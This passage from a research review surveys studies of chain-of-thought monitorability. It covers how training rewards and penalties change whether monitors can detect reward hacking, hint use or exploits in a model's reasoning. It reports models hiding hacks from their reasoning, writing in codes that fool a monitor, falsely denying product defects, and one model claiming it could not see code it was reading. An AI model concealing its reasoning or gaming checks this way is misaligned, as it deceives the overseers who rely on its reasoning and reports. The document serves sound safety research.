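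*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) used this score to track two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, through 800 steps of outcome training. Unlike the model in the ReasoningGym experiment, both had already learned to write long reasoning. The reward depended only on correct answers and the required format. Most tests inserted a hint into a question and measured how well a monitor could detect the hint's influence from the reasoning. The researchers left out tests in which the change to the question altered fewer than 5 per cent of the answers, because there would be too little influence to detect.

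The table gives the change in score for different training data, averaged over both models and several kinds of test.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

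Monitorability rose quickly at first and then levelled off or slipped back. The way the gains are calculated exaggerates this pattern somewhat. The early gain uses the best score within the first 300 steps, so chance variation alone would make it positive, and the later gain is measured from that best score. The differences between kinds of data are harder to explain this way, because the calculation is the same for all of them.

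Training on a subject did not always raise monitorability on that subject. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and substantially on code. Data that rewarded the model for following explicit instructions raised monitorability most consistently. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of this training after 600 steps on the other subjects, the highest scores were 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without any instruction data. The models with the extra stage also trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the comparison is not quite even.

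Monitorability also did not simply follow ability. Its correlation with accuracy was positive for some combinations of model and subject and negative for others.

### Why monitorability can rise while causal importance falls

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. Higher monitorability often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but this result suggests how their findings could fit with those from ReasoningGym. A hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention the hint more often. This helps a monitor even if the model would give the same answer without any reasoning.

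The two studies also differ on whether harder problems make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Korbak and colleagues argue that hard problems force a model to use its text as working memory, which should make the reasoning more informative. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder test questions. Both can be true if a model writes down the calculations it needs but omits the hint that led it to prefer one answer.

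OpenAI's suite covers a broader range of behaviour. Besides tests that change the input, it includes tests of whether a monitor can identify the method a model used on problems with known solutions, and whether it can predict properties of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a software test. The researchers applied these tests to larger models and longer runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and found that reinforcement learning did not materially decrease monitorability. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and monitors did better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

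This is the best evidence that outcome training need not damage a large model's reasoning. It is consistent with the results from the 40 tasks, because an average over many tests can stay level while some tasks get worse, and a monitor can detect a particular behaviour in a text even when that text has little effect on the answer. OpenAI's policy is not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, so the finding does not extend to developers who reward or penalize that reasoning.

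Chance can also distort the results of tests that change the input. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so if a hint has only a small effect, much of the measured difference may be due to chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the suite's datasets and a new filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to such cases.

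### Control over the reasoning text

A model might also leave something out of its reasoning deliberately. To do that, it would need to control what it writes while still solving the problem. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, March 2026) tests this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. The tasks combine problems from existing tests of science, general knowledge and programming with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instructions.

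The 13 models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. The models generally understood the instructions. They often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking one, and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it.

Reinforcement learning also reduced the ability to control written reasoning. The score for this ability fell by more than a factor of ten across training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. This is an open model with seven billion parameters, trained by reward on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that limited control makes monitoring more trustworthy, and that the ability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time.

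Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can each increase control over the reasoning. This conflicts with any general claim that more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) makes reasoning harder to control. It doesn't contradict the OLMo result, because a factor that can raise control may still lower it in a particular run.

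Differences in design could explain the two results. The March study tested reinforcement learning on only one small model and in one subject. A mathematics reward gives no credit for following an instruction to write in lowercase, so a model's ability to follow such instructions can fade as training strengthens whatever style of reasoning finds the right answers. The November study looked at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data together, as parts of the process that produces a finished model. Developers usually also train such models to follow instructions, and that skill could extend to instructions about the reasoning. Testing this plausible explanation would require runs that start from the same model and differ only in whether the reward depends on following instructions.

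If the explanation is right, instruction data has two opposing effects. Xiong and colleagues found that it made models more monitorable on their tests, where nobody asked the models to conceal anything. It might also make a model better able to conceal something when it has a reason to. Checking for that ability requires a control test, which measures whether a model could change what it reveals, because a monitorability test measures only what the model reveals under the test's conditions.

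Compliance with instructions is only an indirect measure of that second ability. A model might be able to omit an incriminating sentence even if it cannot avoid capital letters, and it may never omit one unless told to. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and also that reasoning could become less informative for reasons unrelated to control.

### Separating reward from pretraining

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models could only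 do this with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes at most.

That trend comes from comparing finished models, which differ in pretraining, architecture and rewards all at once. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison when it reported that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on its standard tests, according to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Neither comparison can show that outcome rewards caused the decline. The experiments that follow one model through reinforcement learning isolate the effect of the reward much better, because pretraining and architecture stay the same throughout. Those experiments found mixed effects and no general decline.

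OpenAI's November study points to pretraining and architecture as causes of models' growing ability to solve problems without writing. That ability improved as the pretrained model's *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can later do more without written reasoning. The evidence is correlational, and developers who improve perplexity often change other things too.

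Some changes in architecture have a similar effect. The post mentions reports that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. Looping lets a model carry out more steps in sequence without writing them down, so it needs the text as working memory for fewer problems.

Stronger pretraining can change what an outcome reward does, even if the reward stays the same. As a model becomes able to answer more questions directly, there are more tasks on which R(c) hardly depends on the reasoning, and on those tasks the reward no longer favours reasoning that leads to the answer. Qwen2.5-3B reached roughly this point on some matrix puzzles. A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning could reach it on much harder work. Experiments that compare checkpoints from a single pretrained model cannot detect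 this effect. An experiment that could detect it would apply the same reward to a series of increasingly strong pretrained models and compare how the causal importance of their reasoning changes.

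## Rewarding the reasoning text itself

Developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning text itself, as DeepSeek-AI did to keep R1's reasoning in one language. Training then optimises the text for both that reward and the final answer, much as it can optimise a concept score for both the concept and the label. Whether the text stays informative depends largely on whether it can satisfy both targets at once.

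Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a framework in 2026 for predicting this before training begins. They split the reward for a response into two parts:

$$R(x,c,a)=R_{\text{output}}(x,a)+R_{\text{text}}(x,c)$$

Here x is the question, c the reasoning and a the answer. The output reward shapes the model's computation, since earning it requires whatever work leads to a good answer. The text reward depends only on what the reasoning contains, so it shapes the words. The framework's prediction depends on how compatible the two rewards are.

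| Relation | Condition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model do work that improves the output | A reward for sound steps in a derivation | Rises |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the work accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
| In conflict | No text that scores well can describe the work | A penalty for mentioning cheating, on a task where cheating pays | Falls |

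The classification depends on which behaviour the output reward favours, whatever the developers intended. If they fix the task so that cheating doesn't increase this reward, the same penalty no longer conflicts with it, because an accurate account of an honest solution doesn't trigger the penalty.

### A length penalty on coin flips

One of the framework's test tasks requires a model to follow a coin through a series of flips and report its final state. Suppose the coin starts heads up and five people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. A model that cannot work out the result in one go has to record the state after each person's turn, so the output reward favours keeping a record. The model might write "Ann flips the coin, so it now shows tails", and a similar sentence for each of the other four people.

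A length penalty favours a shorter record, such as "Ann: tails", which is still clear. But a strong enough penalty leaves room for only one character per person, such as "1 1 0 0 1". The model can still use this record to find the answer, but a reader who sees only the digits cannot tell whether they describe a coin, a switch or a list of yes-or-no answers. This is hidden information rather than bypassing, because the decision depends on the text. A length penalty therefore has no fixed place in the classification, since here it is orthogonal when mild and in conflict when severe.

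A less severe penalty did much less damage in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on science questions, and penalised long responses only when every response to a question was right. After 200 training steps, the median length of the reasoning in one test had fallen from 681 tokens to 230. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was, and the average fell only from 3.79 to 3.48, so most of the important steps evidently still fitted into a third of the space. But accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 78 to 59 per cent, and the shorter reasoning may have left out work that the model needed on harder problems.

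The classification predicted the results on the coin task and on a programming task in which a monitor looked for reasoning about a backdoor, a hidden weakness in the code. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. The researchers tested ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from rewards shown in its prompt. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability under similar pressure.

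The framework assumes that reasoning starts out transparent, based on the observation that current models reason in human language and tend to write down the critical steps of difficult problems. It mainly concerns tasks where the model does the important work in its text. If a model can do that work without writing, the output reward does little to constrain the text, and even a weak text reward can determine what the text contains. Two test tasks also can't show how reliably developers could classify the rewards in a large training run, where they may not know which behaviour will earn the most reward.

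### Penalties for mentioning misbehaviour

A penalty on stated intentions is the framework's main example of conflict. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning can stop it from stating them without stopping the behaviour.

Google found a similar pattern in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google studied *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61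 per cent less frequent.

If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most hacks would still have left a trace in the reasoning, though probably a fainter one, given how much the terminology declined.

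In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the decline. Two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Developers can put pressure on the reasoning without grading it at all. Many training methods include a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving far from the version that training started with. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to what the trained model writes. On average, the penalty works like a small additional reward for each token t:

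$$r_{\text{KL}}(t)=-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_0(t)}$$

Here π is the trained model's probability for the token given the text so far, π₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The same calculation works for a whole phrase. If the starting model would write a phrase once in a thousand times and the trained model writes it once in ten, the penalty is β ln 100, or about 0.09 when β is 0.02. A phrase that is equally likely under both models incurs no penalty. The penalty is therefore smaller for reasoning that resembles the starting model's, even if the trained model now behaves differently.

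Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied the effect in preliminary experiments published in June 2026. They trained Olmo-3-32b, an open model, on programming problems that it could solve less than 2 per cent of the time. The instructions described flaws in the tests and told the model not to exploit them, but it learned to do so with and without a KL penalty. Across three repetitions, its reasoning was consistently less faithful to its subsequent actions with the penalty than without it. In another model, Qwen-2.5-32b, mismatches between reasoning and actions were common even without the penalty and rose to nearly 100 per cent with it.

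The penalty made up only about 2 to 3 per cent of the total loss, and the earlier calculation for outcome rewards suggests why that was enough. If a model can find an exploit without writing about it, the output reward is the same whether or not its reasoning mentions the exploit, so even a weak penalty can determine whether it does. The output reward would reinforce that text and counteract the penalty if the model had to work out the exploit in writing. The researchers give a similar explanation. They also found that three other models could nearly always identify known exploits in several test sets without any written reasoning.

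The rewards were in conflict by the framework's definition, even though nobody had written a rule against mentioning exploits. Applying the KL penalty only to the submitted code roughly halved the rate of mismatches. Spillover may explain why some remained. A small direct penalty for mismatched reasoning made the reasoning faithful, but the models that reasoned openly about exploits behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment.

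These experiments used three fixed exploits and relied on a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned them. Some published training methods include a KL penalty and others don't. Leading developers generally don't disclose whether they use one, so it is hard to say how often this effect occurs in practice.

### Rewarding information about the answer

Other rewards on the reasoning are meant to keep it informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) rewards I(A; C | X), the mutual information between the reasoning C and the answer A, given the question X. Concept bottleneck researchers try to reduce extra information about the label, whereas this reward increases information about the answer. A language model can answer without relying on its reasoning, and a monitor can't use reasoning that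 reveals nothing about the answer.

The estimate uses the group of responses that training already samples for each question. For response i, it compares the probability of the answer after the response's own reasoning with its average probability after all n pieces of reasoning in the group:

$$\hat I_i=\log_2\pi(a_i\mid x,c_i)-\log_2\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid x,c_k)$$

Suppose that, in a group of four responses, one response's answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is log₂(0.9/0.3), or about 1.6 bits. If all four pieces of reasoning gave that answer a probability of 0.9, the estimate would be zero. Because the average includes the response's own reasoning, the estimate can't exceed log₂ n for a group of n responses, which is 4 bits for the groups of 16 that Anwar and colleagues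 used. They divide the estimate by the length of the answer, so that longer answers don't get a larger reward, and cap the result.

The reward for causal importance described earlier tests the effect of truncating the reasoning, whereas this one tests the effect of swapping it between responses. If the model gives the same answer whichever reasoning it receives, copying the answer into the reasoning earns nothing, but neither does excellent reasoning. The reward depends on the reasoning and the answer together, so it doesn't fit neatly into the DeepMind framework's split between text and output.

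More information about the answer does not necessarily help a monitor with its particular task. If Y is the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, the total divides into two parts:

$$I(A;C\mid X)=I(Y;C\mid X)+I(A;C\mid X,Y)$$

Only I(Y; C | X) helps the monitor. Reasoning that listed a program's variable names could raise the total without making cheating easier to detect.

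### Results under pressure from a monitor

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks with flaws that a model could exploit. In Python programming, the model could pass the two visible tests without solving the general problem. In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the reward for the translation checked only its grammar, not its meaning. The models had seven billion parameters. The researchers encouraged exploitation with example solutions for programming and hints in the prompt for mathematics.

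On the mathematics and Lean tasks, monitoring became much less accurate when the model received only the task reward. This differs from OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, but these tasks were chosen because they were easy to exploit, so they provide little evidence about the average effect of training. Adding a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged innocent made monitoring worse on all three tasks.

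When the researchers also rewarded mutual information, the model stopped exploiting the Python tests and never began exploiting the mathematics checker. On Lean, exploits became less common but did not disappear. On Python and mathematics, the monitor was about as accurate as when the researchers directly rewarded reasoning that led it to the correct verdict. Unlike that direct reward, which requires knowing the correct verdict for every response, the mutual-information reward needs no labels.

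The table shows *coverage*, another language model's rating from 0 to 4 of how completely the reasoning accounts for the final answer.

| Rewards during training | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Coverage rose substantially on Python and Lean. On mathematics, nearly all of the increase came with the monitor reward, and that reward made monitoring less accurate. A high coverage rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect an exploit. A separate rating of how easily a person could follow the text was close to 4 in every case, even when coverage was below 1 and the text explained little of the answer.

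The researchers also checked whether a more capable model would exploit the new reward. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with the mutual-information reward and varied what the prompt revealed about it. The share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice was 3.8 per cent with an ordinary prompt, 55 per cent when the prompt mentioned a reward for making the answer predictable, and 26 per cent when it described the formula and its weaknesses. Explicit attempts to exploit the reward appeared in only about 1 per cent of responses, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that such gaming made no meaningful difference to the mutual information. But the model's writing did change, and its coverage rating fell from 3.81 to 3.52 in the condition with the most repetition.

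### What keeps the text readable

Reasoning written in a private code would also earn this reward, because a reversible recoding changes neither mutual information nor task loss. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it rewards any notation the model can interpret. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the reward discourages omitting information but not encoding it.

The experiment used simple equations, such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and a three-billion-parameter model. A monitor read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be right, and the model earned extra reward when the monitor predicted a wrong answer. The best strategy was therefore to solve the equation in a notation that only the model could interpret. When the model was trained without the mutual-information reward, the monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per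 cent to about 60 per cent.

Five runs with the mutual-information reward turned out very differently. One produced fully readable reasoning and nearly perfect answers. Three misled the monitor part of the time and solved some of the equations. The fifth produced reasoning that the monitor could not decode. It had by far the highest mutual information, but its accuracy on the equations fell sharply. Its monitor also had different instructions, so the outcome may not be due to chance alone.

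The least readable text thus earned the highest reward. The code was limited by the model's inability to solve equations while using it, and a more capable model might manage this. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the result depended heavily on the monitor's instructions. Under the original instructions, the monitor wrongly rejected 80 per cent of the reasoning despite the mutual-information reward, but under revised instructions the reward almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy.

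Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the estimate with a different model's probabilities. A code that the other model could not decode would then earn no reward. The sufficiency reward described earlier has a similar safeguard. Anwar and colleagues did not test the idea, and they expect it to make estimation and training harder. It would also make the text readable to one particular model, but not necessarily to people.

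### Holding the meaning of the text in place

*Monitorability Is Trainable* takes another approach, which limits how far the meaning of a given text can change. The limit applies to the probabilities of answers after a particular piece of reasoning. It compares the trained model π with the starting model π₀ using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x,c)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid x,c)}-1$$

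Suppose that after a certain text the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. Reversing those probabilities, so that the same text now means B, produces a divergence of 7.1, while lowering the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.8 produces only 0.11. The experiments set the limit between 0.2 and 1, so giving a text a new meaning uses far more of the allowed divergence than a small adjustment does.

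Anwar and colleagues apply the mutual-information reward only to the reasoning tokens and the χ² limit only to the output tokens, although both adjust the same parameters. Unlike a KL penalty on the reasoning, the χ² limit leaves the model free to change the words in its reasoning. The method uses no task reward or monitor feedback. It treats all rewards in the top quarter of a group as equal, which concentrates training on the least informative reasoning.

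The limit preserves how the starting model interprets a text, which may differ from how a person would. If the starting model already interprets an obscure abbreviation correctly, the limit doesn't penalize using it more often. A model that learned language from human writing should mostly interpret text as people do, so the method relies on that starting point to keep the text readable.

Anwar and colleagues tried to repair a model that had learned in earlier training to exploit Python tests while evading a monitor that read only the model's reasoning. The table gives percentages.

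| Model | Responses that exploit the tests | Correct solutions | Exploits flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Mutual-information reward alone | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward with χ² limit of 0.4 | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Without the limit, the monitor flagged more exploits but also raised far more false alarms. The version without the limit scored slightly higher on the monitorability measure used earlier, at about 0.44 against 0.36. The limit had a clearer benefit for problem solving. The model solved more than twice as many problems with the limit, although results without it varied widely between runs.

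To check whether the text had acquired a new meaning, the researchers gave the repaired model's reasoning to the original model and had it write the code. With the limit, the original model solved 47.6 per cent of the problems from that reasoning, and the repaired model solved 48.2 per cent. The repaired model had therefore learned to write different reasoning that the original model could already turn into correct code. This is good evidence that the text had not acquired a new private meaning, at least not one that affects whether the solution is correct.

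This is weaker evidence that the χ² limit prevented a change in the text's meaning, because the text may have kept its meaning without the limit too. In the runs without it, the original model solved 25.9 per cent of the problems from the new reasoning and the trained models solved 22.4 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

A limit tied to the starting model can also preserve bad behaviour. Anwar and colleagues applied the method to a customer-support model that falsely denied known product defects in 55.6 per cent of relevant conversations. The denials disappeared without the limit but fell only to 24.5 per cent with it, although the share of them that a monitor detected rose from 39.5 to 93.1 per cent.

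In several of the paper's examples from the repaired support model, the reasoning cites the internal evidence of a defect and then states the final answer. When the answer is only "yes" or "no", stating it in advance is enough to make it predictable. A monitor can use such a statement, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the answer. The mutual-information term rewards both citing the evidence and stating the answer, without distinguishing between them.

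The method also helped models that had not learned to evade a monitor. Where a length penalty on science questions had reduced monitorability, the method recovered 56 per cent of the loss while keeping 80 per cent of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent. In tests on three sets of harmful requests, two outside monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its response would be safe, which suggests that the gain did not come from a code only the trained model could read.

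Easier prediction did not clearly make answers depend more on the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues counted how many reasoning texts had at least one passage that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer. For the model trained with the length penalty, the share rose from 37 to 42 per cent, but the margins of error overlap. Starting from the model without that training, the share rose from 42 to 45 per cent, while the average text grew from 71 to 115 sentences.

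## Keeping the reward on the answer away from the reasoning

The simplest way to protect written reasoning is never to grade it. A developer who wants to penalise some behaviour shows the grader only the model's answer or actions, and has the reasoning read by a monitor that isn't used in training. OpenAI proposed this rule after experimenting with penalties on stated intentions.

The rule hides the reasoning from the grader, but the grade can still change the reasoning, because the policy gradient applies the same multiplier to the reasoning as to the answer. This often does little harm when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, as the mixed results for outcome rewards suggest. But developers also grade how an answer looks, and may penalise one that mentions something undesirable. Leaving the same thing out of the reasoning can help a model satisfy such a grader.

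### Two kinds of spillover

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Drori and colleagues use the policy gradient to explain how this happens. Write T for the reward for completing the task and P for the penalty on the answer, so that the total reward is T − P. Leaving out the baseline, which does not affect the average update, gives four terms:

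$$\begin{aligned}(T-P)\,\nabla\log\pi(c,a\mid x)=\;&T\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x)-P\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x)\\&+T\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,c)-P\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,c)\end{aligned}$$

As before, x is the question, c the reasoning and a the answer. The term −P∇log π(c | x) makes reasoning less probable if a penalised answer followed it. Drori and colleagues call this effect *conditional spillover* because it arises from later text depending on earlier text.

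Suppose a model always solves a task by reading the solution from a file it should not open. Its reasoning mentions the file half the time. When it does, the answer also mentions the file in 80 per cent of cases. When it does not, the answer mentions the file in only 20 per cent. If success adds 1 to the reward and a mention in the answer subtracts 1, the average reward is 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the file and 0.8 when it does not. The baseline is 0.5, so training discourages reasoning that mentions the file and encourages reasoning that omits it, each with a weight of 0.3, even though no grader reads the reasoning.

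*Parametric spillover* comes from −P∇log π(a | x, c). This term is meant to make the answer less likely to mention the file, but it adjusts parameters that also produce the reasoning. A model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may therefore start to avoid it everywhere.

### Separate models and targeted rewards

To stop parametric spillover, Drori and colleagues use two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that reads it and writes the answer. The idea comes from a proposal by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. To stop conditional spillover, they drop the term −P∇log π(c | x) from the update, a change they call *reward targeting*. The table shows which parameters each term changes.

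| Term | Ordinary training | Separate models | Reward targeting | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x)$ | Shared | Mind | Shared | Mind |
| $-P\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x)$ | Shared | Mind | None | None |
| $T\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,c)$ | Shared | Face | Shared | Face |
| $-P\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,c)$ | Shared | Face | Shared | Face |

Neither remedy alone fully keeps the penalty from affecting the reasoning. With separate models, the penalty still reaches the mind through −P∇log π(c | x), so the mind learns to write reasoning that leads the face to answers that avoid the penalty. With reward targeting, the penalty on the answer still changes parameters that the reasoning also uses. A2R had a similar limitation, since it blocked the rationale predictor's gradient to the selector, but the predictor's output could still affect the selector in other ways.

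When developers combine the remedies, only the task reward trains the reasoning. In the example with the file, both kinds of reasoning always lead to success, so on average training favors neither. The face learns to leave the file out of its answer even when the mind has mentioned it. The answer becomes less candid, but the monitor can still read about the file in the reasoning.

Using two models takes more memory than using one. Reward targeting works only if the developer can compute the task reward and the penalty separately, which is not possible with a preference model that gives a single score for correctness and tone.

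### Results in three environments

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies on three tasks and averaged each result over ten training runs. To measure the detection rate, they applied the check used to penalize the answer to the reasoning as well, but they never included that measurement in the reward.

| Task | Model | What the penalty targeted | Effect of the penalty on the reasoning | Effect of both remedies |
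|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an answer to a checking program | Qwen3-8B | Mentions of the program or of reading its code | Fewer mentions, although the model still read the answer from the code | No spillover, high reward |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8 | Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, same reward |
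| Answering questions with a hint | Qwen3-4B | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, although the model still used the hint | Mentions as common as without a penalty, but reward close to zero |

In the experiments with the checking program and the hints, the researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could be reliably right only by reading it from the program or the hint. Reasoning that didn't mention this therefore left out something the model had done.

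In the polynomial task, by contrast, a model can factor the derivative without ever writing the expanded form. For example, the derivative of (x² − 1)² is 4x³ − 4x when expanded, but the product rule gives 4x(x² − 1) directly. If the expanded form disappears from the reasoning, the model may simply have changed its method. The result shows that a penalty on the answer can change how a model reasons, but not that the model hid anything.

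The remedies improved monitorability with comparable or better task performance in two of the three environments. In the third, which used questions with hints, each remedy alone also kept the hint visible but substantially lowered the training reward. That reward is the sum of the task reward and the penalty, so a total near zero could mean that the model stopped answering correctly, or that it answered correctly but kept mentioning the hint, and the penalty cancelled the task reward.

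### How far the evidence reaches

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, had reported an earlier version of the experiment with the checking program. They used Qwen3-4B and asked it for the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones. They made honest success impossible by adding a random number to the target answer, so the model had to read the answer from the checking program or change the program. Another language model judged whether the explanation accompanying each command talked about reading the program's code, without seeing the command or the reasoning.

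After 10,000 training episodes with this judge, its penalty score for the reasoning was about 0.13, compared with 0.32 without the penalty. The reward did not include this score. In one response, the model wrote that it could not see the program's code in the turn in which it read the code. The success rate was 82.6 per cent, 11 points lower than without the penalty.

A simpler penalty on the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, almost eliminated the phrase from the reasoning without affecting success. Using separate models made the phrase more frequent in only five of ten runs. This fits the analysis of the four terms, since separate models alone do not stop conditional spillover.

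Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several caveats in a comment. The cheat was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. The experiment with the judge covered a single task, on which the model might learn a narrow trick, and cheating was the only way to earn the task reward. The judge also graded the model's explanation of its actions with the actions removed, which is about as close as one can get to grading the reasoning without reading it. Shah suggested that the lower success rate might be good news, either because rewards that encourage concealment make models less competitive or because the penalty actually reduced cheating.

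lukemarks accepted the caveats but disputed the last point. In a run four times as long, the score for the reasoning fell further, to 0.05, while success rose to 87 per cent. That is still below the roughly 94 per cent reached without the penalty, and it comes from one run, but it suggests that more training can increase concealment and recover some of the lost performance. lukemarks also answered Shah's question about how hard the effect had been to find. The two phrases were the first that lukemarks and colleagues tried, and only the judge's instructions needed some adjustment.

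Tomek Korbak, lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked about models other than Qwen and expected spillover to shrink in larger models and those with more reasoning training. He also noted that a model can avoid a single word by making it less probable everywhere, which would not work for subtler kinds of concealment. The result with the judge partly addresses this, because the judge assesses meaning rather than a single word. Korbak suggested giving the reasoning and the answer separate vocabularies, which would take fewer resources than using two models.

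The later paper answers the objection about a single task, but not the others. In all three environments, the penalty targeted something closely tied to how the model solved the task, and the model could leave it out of the reasoning and still succeed. Drori and colleagues note that their results are compatible with earlier findings that models do not conceal reasoning they need to complete a task. Their claim that training on outputs generally causes spillover is broader than these experiments can support. A reward for polite answers, for example, might have little effect on the information a monitor needs from the reasoning.

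*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning also becomes harder to monitor when the task reward does not match what the developers want. A ban on grading the reasoning does not address this problem, and separate models would not fix it either, because the mistaken reward would still train the model that does the reasoning.

### Lapses at Anthropic

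Following the rule is also hard in practice. Anthropic's general policy is not to train against monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activations, but it disclosed two exceptions in its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

Selecting training data can also affect the reasoning. Early in training, the model learned to imitate transcripts from previous models, and some of these transcripts had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. Such a filter works much like a grade. If it removes transcripts whose reasoning looks bad, the new model sees fewer examples of that reasoning, even though no reward changed.

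The other exception was a technical error that gave the code computing the reward access to the reasoning. It affected about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, all in computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the reasoning was passed to a preference model, which scores text by predicting how much people would like it. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

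Anthropic later revised the figures. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), estimates the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning as follows.

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
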